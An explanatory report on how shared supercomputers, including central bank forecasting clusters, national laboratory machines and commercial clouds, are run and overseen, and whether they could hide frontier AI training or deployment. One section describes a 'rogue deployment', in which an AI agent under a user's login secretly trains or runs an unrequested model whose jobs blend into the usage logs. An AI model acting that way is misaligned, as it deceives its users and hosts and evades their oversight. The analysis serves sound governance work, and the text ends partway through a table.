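# Security and Oversight of Supercomputers That Run Economic Forecasts and Frontier AI

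## What is a shared supercomputer, and what counts as unauthorised use of one?

A supercomputer is a cluster of thousands of computers, connected by a fast network, that work together as a single machine. Scientists use supercomputers for calculations that smaller machines couldn't finish in time, such as weather forecasts and simulations of new materials. Central banks, national laboratories and trading firms also run clusters, some of them for economic forecasting. Some of these clusters can also train or run advanced AI models.

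Most supercomputers are shared by many projects and user communities at once. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives this as one reason why they are harder to secure than ordinary office systems. The owner lets other people run programs on the machine and needs a way to tell whether those are the programs it agreed to. An unauthorised deployment is an AI model that someone trains or runs on a cluster without the approval that the host's rules require. Whether anyone would notice one depends a good deal on what traces an ordinary job leaves.

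### One job, from login to usage record

Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is a useful example because its operator, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), publishes a detailed manual. (Its name is unrelated to the term "frontier AI", which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.) OLCF's *Frontier User Guide* lists 9,856 compute nodes, the individual computers that do the calculating. Each has one conventional 64-core processor and, by OLCF's count, eight graphics processors (GPUs).

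A user connects from outside to one of 17 login nodes by typing a PIN followed by a six-digit code from a small electronic fob. The code changes every 30 seconds. Login nodes are for editing programs, managing files and submitting jobs. Many people share them, and OLCF may kill heavy programs there without warning. Heavy computation belongs on the compute nodes, which users reach through the scheduler, the software that queues jobs, assigns them processors and records who used what. Frontier uses an open-source scheduler called Slurm.

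To submit a job, the user writes a short script. The guide's example specifies the project whose allocation the job will use, the job's name, a time limit of one hour and a request for 1,024 nodes. It then lists the commands to copy the input into place, start the program and copy the output somewhere safe. Slurm puts the job in a queue, ordered mostly by waiting time. However, OLCF has a government mandate to favour very large jobs, so a job that needs 5,645 nodes or more enters the queue as if it had already waited eight days. Jobs in the main queue can run for at most 12 hours, and the smallest for at most two.

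Once enough nodes are free, Slurm assigns them and the script starts. The program reads and writes its data on Orion, a 679-petabyte shared file system that every compute node can reach. Each project has its own directories there, some private to one user and some open to the whole team. OLCF deletes files on Orion after 90 days, so users have to archive anything they want to keep.

When the job ends, Slurm writes an end record, and OLCF charges the project for the number of nodes multiplied by hours. The example job would use 1,024 node-hours if it ran for its full hour. These are deducted from the project's allocation, its approved amount of computing time, which is 20,000 node-hours for the guide's sample project. The charge is the same whether the program kept every core busy or only two per node. OLCF totals finished jobs once a day, so a job that starts on Tuesday and ends on Wednesday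 appears in Thursday's figures, though the live queue shows it sooner. A project that exceeds its allocation can still run jobs, but at lower priority.

An investigator would start with the usage record. *sacct*, the manual page for the command that displays it, is published by SchedMD, the company behind Slurm. It lists the user, the account, the job's name, the nodes, the start and end times, the energy consumed and the full command that submitted the job. The energy figure is reliable only if the job had its nodes to itself. Slurm keeps the job's script only at sites that have switched that option on, and SchedMD's *Overview* describes accounting as a whole as optional. The user chooses the job's name. An administrator can therefore see who ran a job, where and for how long, but needs other evidence to work out what the program was calculating.

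The scheduler and the logs are on management servers that ordinary users cannot reach directly. Guo and colleagues treat the management servers, login nodes, compute nodes and storage as four separate security zones.

### GPUs, FLOP, training and inference

Scientific simulation and modern AI both require enormous quantities of simple arithmetic, much of which can be done at the same time. A conventional processor has a few dozen powerful cores, while a GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Because both workloads suit GPUs, a cluster bought for simulations may also be able to run AI.

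A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures an amount of work, which AI researchers call compute, and FLOP/s measures speed. A chip's speed depends heavily on how many digits each number carries. The H200, a GPU that NVIDIA sells for both AI and scientific computing, reaches 67 trillion FLOP/s on the 64-bit numbers that much scientific work needs. On 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for most AI training, it ordinarily reaches about 990 trillion. NVIDIA lists twice that speed, 1,979 trillion, because it counts a shortcut for data with many zeros. Frontier's headline speed of about two exaflops, or two quintillion operations a second, is for 64-bit numbers, so it cannot be used directly in calculations about AI.

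The AI models discussed here are neural networks, which are long sequences of multiplications and additions containing billions of adjustable numbers called model weights. To set the weights during training, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error in the output, slightly adjusts every weight to reduce it, and repeats this with new batches for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model with its weights fixed, for instance to answer a question. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, gives a rule of thumb that training a language model takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, while a single pass through the finished network takes about two FLOP per weight for each token.

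The same notes estimate the compute of a training run from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves, typically 30 to 50% for large ones. Turned round, the formula gives the time:

time = compute ÷ (number of GPUs × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H200 GPUs would take 29 days to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that Epoch AI has used to pick out very large models. Together the chips deliver 10,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so the run would last 2.5 million seconds. It would take 39 days at 30% utilisation and about 23 at 50%. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the same GPUs four years at 40% utilisation.

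Inference uses a shared machine very differently from training. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) describes training as work that may occupy GPUs for long periods and carries its state forward, and inference as usually lighter work that splits easily into independent pieces. Long training runs save checkpoints, copies of the half-trained weights from which a later job can resume. On a cluster with Frontier's 12-hour limit, the 29-day run above would take about sixty consecutive jobs, each on 10,000 GPUs. Running a finished model can be much less conspicuous. NVIDIA's benchmarks run Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion weights, on one H200. The most capable models need more than that, but still only a small part of a large machine.

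A model's weights are files, and anyone who can copy them can run the model elsewhere without repeating the training. On a shared cluster, they usually end up on shared storage. Alnasir warns that default permissions on such systems are rarely enough when checkpoints and trained models hold sensitive information, and recommends restricting access to them in the same way as access to the original data.

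### Host, tenant, developer and auditor

The host is the body that owns or operates the cluster. A tenant is a person or organisation whose work runs on a cluster someone else owns. The AI developer is whoever made the model, and the auditor is whoever checks that the rules allowed the work run on the cluster.

For example, the US Department of Energy (DOE), which funds Oak Ridge and other national laboratories, opened some of its machines to outside researchers as part of a national scheme for sharing AI resources. Through a single portal, researchers could reach a set of AI test machines at Argonne National Laboratory and an older Oak Ridge supercomputer, Summit. The laboratory is the host and the researcher is the tenant. A researcher who trains a new model is also its developer, but one who downloads a company's released model is only a tenant, and the company may never learn that its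 model is running on that cluster.

Commercial firms, too, may use chips that other firms own. Epoch AI first published estimates of who owns the world's AI chips, then built a second database of who uses them, presented in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). By contrast, a company that trains its own model in its own data centre is both host and developer, and it is also its own auditor if nobody from outside checks the work.

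That last combination causes the most trouble. At Oak Ridge, the organisation that runs Frontier also keeps the usage record. This arrangement is sensible for catching tenants who break the rules, but useless when the host breaks them. A verifier is an outside auditor for that situation. It checks the declared workload, meaning the work the operator says its machine is doing, without having to trust the operator.

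### Four cases of unauthorised deployment

The most familiar case of unauthorised use is an outsider with stolen credentials who logs in as a real user and submits jobs in that user's name. This deceives both the host, whose login system accepts the intruder as a legitimate user, and the account's owner, whose project is charged for the jobs. The rules of NLR, the National Laboratory of the Rockies, forbid impersonating another user or misusing credentials. If anyone but the registered owner uses a login at NERSC, a Department of Energy computing centre in California, the centre treats the password as shared and disables all of the owner's usernames. A project manager must then explain in writing before NERSC considers restoring access. Read literally, this rule covers owners whose passwords were stolen as well as those who shared them.

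The host could in principle spot the intruder from unusual login times or locations. The project's members might also notice, because OLCF shows them how much each member has used. They would have good reason to ask questions if, for example, a colleague's account had used several thousand node-hours while that colleague was on holiday.

Unapproved work is harder to spot when the person running it is an approved user. Idaho National Laboratory's policy is that people should use its machines for the purpose stated on their account request and get approval before any change. A chemist whose account is for calculating the properties of molecules would break that rule by training a language model without that approval, even if every job stayed within the account's allocation. Approval can also expire. When an allocation ends with the year, NERSC lets the user log in for another 14 days but accepts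 no more jobs.

Here the user deceives the host, whoever approved the project, and perhaps the project's leader. The login and account are genuine, so to find the mismatch, the host's staff would have to examine what the program does. They could check its files, its script if the site keeps scripts, or the machine's telemetry, meaning its measurements of its own power, temperature and processor use.

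When a host hides work from a regulator, or from a verifier acting for one, the work fits the definition of unauthorised deployment a little awkwardly, because the host has approved it. But the host lacks an approval that a law or binding agreement requires it to get from someone else. The host's own administrators can see the work and may well be running it, and a tenant may be complicit or know nothing. Logs are weak evidence in this case because the host writes them and can alter them.

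Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that does not pass through the host's software. Everything a GPU does leaves a physical trace, and in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) use a single chip's power draw to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a similar measurement more narrowly, to check whether a chip is doing only the work its operator declared. An inspector would still need the host's cooperation to get a probe into the building.

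The remaining case is a rogue deployment, an unauthorised deployment that AI agents start and run without human knowledge or permission. An AI agent is a model that can act through software, for example by writing programs and submitting jobs, and many users would find one helpful on a cluster. If the agent starts training or running a model that nobody asked for, that is a rogue deployment. If a user told the agent to do it, it is a case of an approved user running unapproved work.

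In a rogue deployment, the agent deceives its user, the host, and any developer or project leader who believes it is doing its assigned task. It does not need to steal anything, because it already works under the user's login. The host could see the agent's jobs in the queue and the usage record, but they would look like any others, under a familiar name. The user, or whoever supplies the agent, could see more if they keep a log of the agent's commands where the agent cannot edit it and somebody reads it.

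## Which supercomputers forecast the economy, and could they run frontier AI?

Most of the clusters that central banks run for their economists are far too small to train a frontier AI model, and few of their chips suit the work. The largest in the Federal Reserve System, the US central bank, is BigTex, according to *BigTex High-Performance Computing*, a public page from the Dallas Fed, one of the System's twelve regional banks. Federal Reserve economists and their co-authors use BigTex for problems too demanding for an office computer. It is only loosely a forecasting machine. The bank lists 31 published papers that BigTex helped to produce, and only one has "forecasting" in its title. Others study tariffs, unemployment insurance and universal basic income.

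The page gives no node count, processor type or speed for BigTex. SC19's *HPC and the FRB of Dallas* (2019), a summary of a supercomputing conference talk, describes a partnership with the University of Texas at Dallas, whose administrators deployed the system. It was the first cluster open to every economist in the Federal Reserve. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), which lends out parts of its retired supercomputers, also provided the Dallas Fed with 20 racks from a machine called Stampede. According to TACC's *Legacy Computing Program*, the bank had too little room for them, so a partner organisation houses them. TACC doesn't name BigTex, but the two accounts are consistent with the racks being part of it.

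If BigTex began with those racks, it is hard to say who hosted it, because TACC lent the hardware, a partner provided the building, a university's staff set up the system and a central bank's economists used it. TACC also warns borrowers that retired hardware usually has no warranty and may not always work with new software updates, which can make the machine harder to keep secure.

More is public about the Kansas City Fed's machines at its research centre, CADRE (the Center for the Advancement of Data and Research in Economics). Lougee, Morley and Watson (2018), in *The Road to Cyberinfrastructure at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City*, recall that in 2002 the bank linked its computers into a shared pool, with a scheduler that researchers rarely used. At any one time, 80% of the researchers would be working on one or two computers while the other computers sat idle. If one person overloaded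 a computer, everybody on it lost their work. CADRE later put all its resources under a scheduler, mainly for efficiency. This also helped oversight, because a job that bypasses the scheduler doesn't appear in its records.

By 2018, CADRE's compute nodes had 16 cores each, and a few other nodes had GPUs or similar accelerators. Its next cluster, Bear, started work in 2019 with a mix of 16-core and 28-core nodes. Lougee, Robinson and colleagues (2020) report in *Bear* that the cluster typically received about 250 jobs a day, the vast majority of which needed only a single core or a single node. The average wait was about half an hour, but one very large job temporarily raised it to four and a half days, so a month-long training run would have been hard for other users to miss.

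Other central banks had similar machines around that time. *Computing platforms for big data analytics and artificial intelligence* (Bruno, Jani and colleagues, 2020) drew on a workshop attended by about 30 organisations, including central banks and statistical offices. It gives 16 to 64 nodes, with a total of 64 to 256 cores, as a common cluster size, citing the Bank of Canada's platform as an example. Four of the 9,856 nodes in Frontier, the Oak Ridge supercomputer, would match the 256 cores at the top of that range without using their GPUs.

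### Why forecasters need a cluster

Central banks do much of their forecasting with dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which are sets of equations for how households, firms and the central bank behave over time as random shocks hit the economy. Some numbers in the equations, such as how strongly the central bank reacts to inflation, are unknown. To estimate them, a computer picks a set of candidate values, solves the model, calculates how well the solution fits past data, accepts or rejects the set, and then tries another. Atkinson, Richter and Throckmorton (2018), in *The Zero Lower Bound and Estimation Accuracy*, repeated this cycle 80,000 times for each dataset.

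With linear equations, each cycle took about two thousandths of a second, so a single core finished a dataset in roughly three minutes. However, central banks have been reluctant to cut interest rates below zero, and this floor puts a kink in the equations. A model that takes full account of the floor has to be solved by successive approximation, and each candidate is then tested against 40,000 simulated versions of the economy. Each cycle then took seven or eight seconds on 16 cores. On average, a dataset took 149 hours if interest rates never reached the floor and 186 hours if they stayed there for 30 quarters.

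To find out which method gave the most accurate estimates, Atkinson and colleagues needed many datasets with known answers. They built an artificial economy, chose its true values, and generated 50 histories for each of six lengths of time at the floor. By the timings above, running the slow method once on all 300 histories would take between 700,000 and 900,000 core-hours. They also ran variations, and Throckmorton (2019), in *Economics Modeling with HPC*, puts the project's use of the William & Mary university cluster alone at about 6.5 million processor-hours.

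The Dallas Fed includes this paper in BigTex's list, but the acknowledgments in a 2019 draft also list the Kansas City Fed, TACC and four universities as providers of computing time. Economists with a very large job may therefore run it on several general-purpose scientific clusters, as ordinary users alongside other scientists.

The slow method had some advantages, but Atkinson and colleagues judged them too small to justify the extra computing time. They recommend approximating the kinked model with pieces of linear models, which took one or two hours on a single core, and using the time saved to make the model itself more realistic.

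Most forecasting with standard models probably still runs on ordinary computers, though the exact share is hard to estimate. A linear model takes three minutes on one core, and even the slow method took about a week on 16 cores, which Atkinson and colleagues consider feasible on a workstation. Lougee and colleagues found that many of the Kansas City Fed's researchers want only familiar desktop programs such as Stata and Matlab, and that 80% need a virtual desktop. A cluster is most useful when economists have to repeat the work many times before a deadline. For example, DSGE.jl's *Macroeconomic Forecasting with DSGEs Using Julia and Parallel Computing* describes software that spreads forecasting over several processors.

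### CANVAS, a simulated Canada

Agent-based models simulate individual households and firms and add up the results, instead of solving equations for the economy as a whole. The Bank of Canada has one called CANVAS, which is one of the first that a central bank has used to support its projections, according to Hommes, He and colleagues in *CANVAS*. It represents Canada at a scale of 1 to 100. Their figures for late 2019 add up to about 13,000 firms in 19 industries, with 190,000 employees and a similar number of people outside the labour force.

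Each step of the simulation is one quarter. Every firm first forecasts growth and inflation from their recent values, using a simple rule that it updates as new figures arrive. It then adjusts its price or production based on the previous quarter's demand. A firm that couldn't meet demand raises its price if it was charging less than its competitors, and otherwise raises production. A firm with unsold goods cuts its price if it was charging at least the average, and otherwise cuts production. The price also depends on the firm's costs and its inflation forecast.

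Workers then look for jobs and households shop. Households are more likely to visit some firms than others, depending on price and size, and may find a firm has sold out. A simulated central bank sets the interest rate using a rule that it, too, re-estimates every quarter. Firms buy materials from one another, so a shortage in one industry can spread to the rest. The model includes random shocks, so each run gives one possible future, and a forecaster needs many runs to see the range.

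Hommes and colleagues tested CANVAS on data they had not used to set it up. They compared it with the Bank of Canada's own large DSGE model and with a vector autoregression (VAR), a purely statistical model that predicts each variable from the recent values of several. CANVAS was competitive with both, and it beat the DSGE model on GDP growth and on major components of GDP such as consumption. Being competitive with a VAR is a modest achievement, since a VAR is quick and easy to run, but a VAR has too little economic structure to be useful for many policy questions. The bank uses CANVAS alongside its older models, including for "what if" scenarios.

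Simulating a country household by household takes far less computation than training a frontier AI model. Suppose each of about 400,000 simulated people and firms needed a million operations per quarter, which is probably generous. Running a three-year forecast ten thousand times would then take about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 200 million times larger.

### Will AI forecasting bring in GPUs?

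Central banks already use machine learning on a small scale. Bruno and colleagues describe them using it, along with other new techniques, to forecast inflation, house prices, unemployment and GDP, sometimes from unusual data such as prices collected automatically from online shops. They mention GPUs only as a possible part of a cluster. Lougee and colleagues noted in 2018 that GPUs were already popular with the data science team at the Kansas City Fed, and by 2020 more of the bank's researchers were taking up machine learning.

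The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City now has several clusters, which it calls "medium scale" in a recent job advert, *High Performance Computing (HPC) Engineer*. The duties include supporting GPUs. Applicants must know how to run a scheduler, but experience with AI workloads is only preferred. GPUs can also speed up conventional economics, so a central bank that buys them may not want them for AI. *From CPU to GPU*, a paper in a volume on data science in central banking, compares them with ordinary processors for numerical problems.

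Economic history is short, which also limits how much training an economic forecasting model can use. Atkinson and colleagues' artificial histories each covered three variables over 120 quarters, a typical length for real data too. Each history therefore had 360 numbers, while developers train large language models on trillions of words. Big databases of individual prices or payments would justify more computing power. But a bank that wanted a large general-purpose model could download one that was already trained and run it on a few GPUs.

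### How a hedge fund's cluster came to train language models

The clearest example of a forecasting machine later used for advanced AI comes from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to decide what to trade. High-Flyer forecast markets, not the economy. Its co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up the AI company DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the fund, and DeepSeek used High-Flyer's computers, including a cluster called Fire-Flyer II.

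Liang also co-wrote DeepSeek's own technical account of the machine. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) dates its construction to 2021 and lists 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs in about 1,250 nodes. The team bought the chips as plug-in cards and designed the nodes around them instead of following Nvidia's standard design. By their measurements, this gave about 80% of the standard design's performance for 60% of the cost. It also cut each node's power consumption from 4.2 kilowatts to 2.5, so the GPU nodes together would draw roughly 3 megawatts.

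Fire-Flyer II was an AI machine from the start, but it was designed for much smaller models. Popular models at the time had under a billion weights and fitted easily on one GPU, so the eight GPUs in each node could share one network connection instead of the nine in Nvidia's design. Large language models are too big for one GPU, so engineers have to split them across many GPUs that constantly exchange data.

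To make this work, An and colleagues added bridges that connected the GPUs in pairs, scheduled the work so that the eight GPUs in a node didn't all use the network at once, and wrote their own communication software. With these changes, they could train DeepSeekMoE-16B, an early DeepSeek language model with 16 billion weights, on as many as 640 GPUs. Going from 40 GPUs to 640 made each training step about 12 times faster, compared with 16 times under perfect scaling.

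The cluster's scheduler also suited long training runs. It can interrupt a job, have it save its progress and resume it later. Long jobs also save a checkpoint about every five minutes, so a hardware failure loses very little work. The scheduler encourages users to train on many GPUs at once, which An and colleagues credit with helping to keep the GPUs 99% occupied.

This was not unauthorised deployment in the sense used here, because the people who controlled the machine chose to use it this way. But it shows how little a host may have to change. High-Flyer already owned the chips, the storage and the building, and it added some connectors and a lot of software to turn them into a machine for training language models. Outsiders would have had little reason to notice the change.

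### How long would 10²⁵ FLOP take?

An A100 has a nominal peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 of them deliver 10,000 × 312 trillion × 0.4, or about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

A utilisation of 40% looks realistic for Fire-Flyer II. An and colleagues measured 220 trillion FLOP/s per GPU on matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, which caps utilisation at about 70%. In a training test, they ran a model with 13 billion weights on 512 GPUs, and each step processed 8.4 million tokens in 9.7 seconds. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token, that comes to 131 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 42% of the nominal peak.

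So the assumption holds for 512 GPUs. It is more doubtful for all 10,000, because communication takes up more of the time as a job grows, and only a limited number of links connected the two halves of Fire-Flyer II. At 30% utilisation, the run would last 124 days. This calculation shows what the machine could do, not the size of any model DeepSeek trained on it.

A processor-only cluster at the top of the common range for central banks has 256 cores. At 50 billion FLOP/s per core, a reasonable speed for processors of that period, it peaks at about 13 trillion FLOP/s, or 1/24 of a single A100. Campus Technology's *Texas Advanced Computing Center to Deploy One of the World’s Most Powerful* (2011) gives a planned peak of almost two petaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for several thousand Stampede servers with two conventional processors each. This is an upper bound for hardware like the Dallas Fed's,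 since the Dallas Fed received only 20 racks. The table applies the same 40% to every machine.

| Machine | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank cluster, 256 cores | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 62,000 years |
| All of Stampede's planned conventional processors | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 400 years |
| Eight H200 GPUs | 7.9 × 10¹⁵ | 100 years |
| Fire-Flyer II, 10,000 A100 GPUs | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 93 days |
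| 10,000 H200 GPUs | 9.9 × 10¹⁸ | 29 days |

The first two rows use speeds for 64-bit numbers. Conventional processors can work about twice as fast on 32-bit numbers, so 400 years might become 200. But 40% is very optimistic for a cluster like CADRE's in 2018, which connected its nodes with 10-gigabit Ethernet. Fire-Flyer II's connections were 20 times faster.

The economists' biggest jobs are small on this scale too. The 6.5 million processor-hours at William & Mary would have totaled about 10²¹ FLOP if every core had run at a full speed of 50 billion FLOP/s. Fire-Flyer II could do that much arithmetic in a quarter of an hour, but only with 16-bit numbers, which would probably be too imprecise for the economics.

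Fire-Flyer II has itself fallen behind. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times as much computation as a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have occupied Fire-Flyer II for nearly 13 years. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer at the frontier, although the EU's AI Act still uses that figure as a legal threshold.

### The forecasting machines that matter for AI oversight

Whether a cluster could train frontier AI depends far more on the number and type of its chips than on what its owner uses them for. BigTex and the 2018–2020 generation of central bank clusters pose no realistic risk of hidden frontier training, and adding a handful of GPUs would not change that. Trading firms could pose such a risk. High-Flyer had 10,000 suitable GPUs two years before DeepSeek existed, and the public knows so much about them largely because the same people later published AI research. A fund that only traded would have strong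 reasons to keep such a cluster secret.

Large scientific supercomputers also belong on the list, though economists are only a few of their users. An and colleagues consider older machines such as Stampede 2 unsuitable for AI training, because they were designed mainly for 64-bit arithmetic and their chips don't support the 16-bit numbers that AI uses. They expect GPU-based machines such as Frontier, Aurora, Summit and Perlmutter to perform well. An economist with an allocation on one of those has access to hardware that can train large models.

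No published research appears to treat forecasting machines as a separate security class, and their hardware gives little reason to do so. A rule based on purpose would cover BigTex, which has been used for papers on unemployment insurance, but could easily miss a hedge fund's cluster. It would make more sense to sort clusters by how many AI-capable chips they have, how fast the connections between those chips are, and who can submit jobs.

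Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a central bank with a few modern GPUs could end up hosting an unapproved model that it could never have trained. An intruder or a careless user would be more likely to bring in an existing model than to create a new one on the bank's machine. It could be an open model or one with stolen weights, since the weights of the most capable models are mostly not public.

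## On what terms do governments and companies host frontier AI?

The owner of a machine doesn't always control the AI that runs on it. A developer may give the host a copy of the model's weights, keep the weights and answer queries over a network, or load the weights onto rented chips itself. The arrangement the parties agree to largely determines who can read the usage records and who can stop the work.

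### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

The US government has put a company's frontier model on one of its own supercomputers at least once, in an unusually well-documented case. The supercomputer, Venado, is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for those weapons. Venado dates from 2024 and has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine a conventional processor with a GPU, plus 920 without GPUs.

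OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes the original agreement, from January of that year. OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install o1 or a later model in the same series, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Researchers from the three NNSA laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the model. For nuclear security work, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. It didn't specify who would review the uses, or whether OpenAI could refuse one.

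In May 2025, OpenAI's representative brought the laboratory the weights of o3, a newer model than the agreement had named. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, so someone had to carry the files in. Joshua Keating, who visited the following January, recounts in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that the representative came with armed guards and carried the weights in locked metal briefcases.

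At first, scientists used the model for many kinds of research. The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network, as it had always planned. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that the move had happened earlier in the year and that Venado was now running o3 for national security research, including work on how plutonium ages. (Keating dates the move to August.) The move cut off some scientific projects that had been using the machine, which shows that even approved users can lose access when the host's priorities change.

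Users type questions at their desktop computers, much as the public does with ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Keating that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

Venado is well suited to running a frontier model but not to training one. Keating gives its speed as around 10 exaflops, which matches Nvidia's figures only for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, its GPUs would take about 114 days to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP and almost 16 years to complete one the size of Grok 4's.

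This arrangement gives the host a lot of control. Because the system is closed, OpenAI can't remotely monitor it, update the model or switch the model off. The laboratory's administrators run the machine and presumably keep its logs. OpenAI could oversee use only through its cleared researchers or the contract, and the two organisations' announcements don't cover whether OpenAI can see records of use or demand the weights back. If a researcher at one of the three laboratories misused the model, people outside the classified system might never find out.

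A copy of a model on a closed network also goes out of date. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and a laboratory that wants a newer model on such a network needs another delivery.

### The Genesis Mission and its industrial partners

In November 2025 the Department of Energy began a much broader programme, the Genesis Mission, to bring AI into the work of all its national laboratories. According to Keating, the programme had an initial budget of $320 million and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. It ended its first year with 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the programme's head, Darío Gil, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds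 to the programme.

A few weeks before the programme began, the department had announced Solstice, its most ambitious AI machine. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes it as planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. A smaller sister machine, Equinox, was to have 10,000 and arrive in 2026, according to an Argonne press release reprinted by Citizen Newspaper Group as *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. In the meantime, Oracle would give the department's scientists access to its own AI computers, which used Nvidia's chips.

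Solstice would be powerful enough to train a frontier model. A Blackwell GPU can perform up to roughly 2.25 quadrillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation Solstice could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in about 31 hours and match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about two months. Utilisation would probably be lower across so many GPUs, but even at 20%, matching Grok 4 would take about four months.

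NVIDIA describes a new partnership model for Solstice, "including industry investments and use cases". Companies may therefore help to pay for the machine and also run work on it. Their work could range from a few joint research projects to commercial training runs that share the machine with federal science.

This difference matters for oversight. An ordinary tenant accepts the host's rules in return for computing time, and the host can end its access. A company that has paid for part of the machine has much more power to negotiate. For example, it might want to keep its training data and methods from the laboratory's staff, and the contract would then have to specify how closely they could examine its jobs. It would be sensible to publish those terms before the first company starts using the machine.

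Los Alamos is also getting two new machines, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia's next generation of chips. Keating reports that one is for weapons research and the other is for less secret science, partly to replace what scientists lost when Venado moved. He expected both machines in summer 2026, but by that July NNSA (2026) expected only a first test server that summer, with full deployment in 2027 and 2028. NNSA wants the machines to run AI agents as well as conventional simulations.

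### Public machines for open research

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) aims to give American researchers and teachers access to AI resources that their own institutions can't afford. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it and started a pilot in January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states, in its first two and a half years.

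In September 2026 NSF gave the programme a permanent operator by awarding the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years. San Diego will run an operations centre with TACC, the Texas centre that lent the Dallas Fed its racks. The operations centre will build a single national portal, support users and coordinate the organisations that provide the resources.

A budget of $7 million a year pays for coordinating the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), not for a frontier cluster. Federal agencies, universities and companies own the computers, and NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners. DOE divides NAIRR into strands, including an open strand with coordinated allocations and a secure strand for research that needs privacy or security protections.

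This spreads control across many providers. A researcher might prepare data on a university's cluster, train a small model at a national laboratory and compare it with a company's model over the internet. Each provider would have records of its own part and could stop it, but none would automatically see the whole project. The new portal could help if it links these records, though its published tasks mostly involve making resources easier to use.

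Ownership of public supercomputers is clearer in Europe, where the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the EU and participating countries fund together, buys the machines and has national centres run them. Its largest, JUPITER, opened in 2025 at the Jülich research centre in Germany with about 24,000 GPUs similar to Venado's. At 40% utilisation, they could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 days. EuroHPC allocates the EU's share of the computing time, while Germany allocates its own.

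Ordinary allocations are much smaller than that. In 2025, EuroHPC offered start-ups and small companies free computing time for AI projects, with a fast route for requests of up to 50,000 GPU-hours. Larger projects had to go through a slower competition. On JUPITER's chips, 50,000 GPU-hours provides about 7 × 10²² FLOP. The size of an allocation is therefore a safeguard, since a tenant who wanted to secretly train a model using 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 140 of the largest fast-route grants.

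Britain's equivalent is the AI Research Resource. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI, opened fully in 2025 at the University of Bristol with 5,448 GPUs of the same generation, which can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 54 days. The government paid for it and offers much of its computing time to researchers through competitive calls. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has had priority access to the resource.

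A tenant who trains a model on JUPITER or Isambard-AI normally controls the weights, but the host stores the files and its administrators run the scheduler.

### Renting a commercial cloud

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has trained and run them on computers rented from Amazon and Google. Both companies have also invested in Anthropic, and Google makes competing models.

The cloud company owns the buildings and chips, and it can measure power, network traffic and how long each customer uses each chip. The customer decides what to run, holds the weights and keeps the records of what its model does. The customer usually encrypts its files, and cloud companies have good commercial reasons not to look inside a customer's programs. The cloud company can still turn off the chips. Amazon's standard customer agreement, for example, allows it to suspend a customer whose use creates a security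 risk or who falls behind on payments. A customer as large as Anthropic will have negotiated its own contract, and such contracts are mostly secret.

The table compares the arrangements. Few hosts publish their contracts, so the last two columns are partly inferred from who runs the hardware. The final row covers customers who send queries to the developer's service without ever receiving the weights.

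| Arrangement | Who owns the machine | Who holds the weights | Who can see the logs | Who can stop the work |
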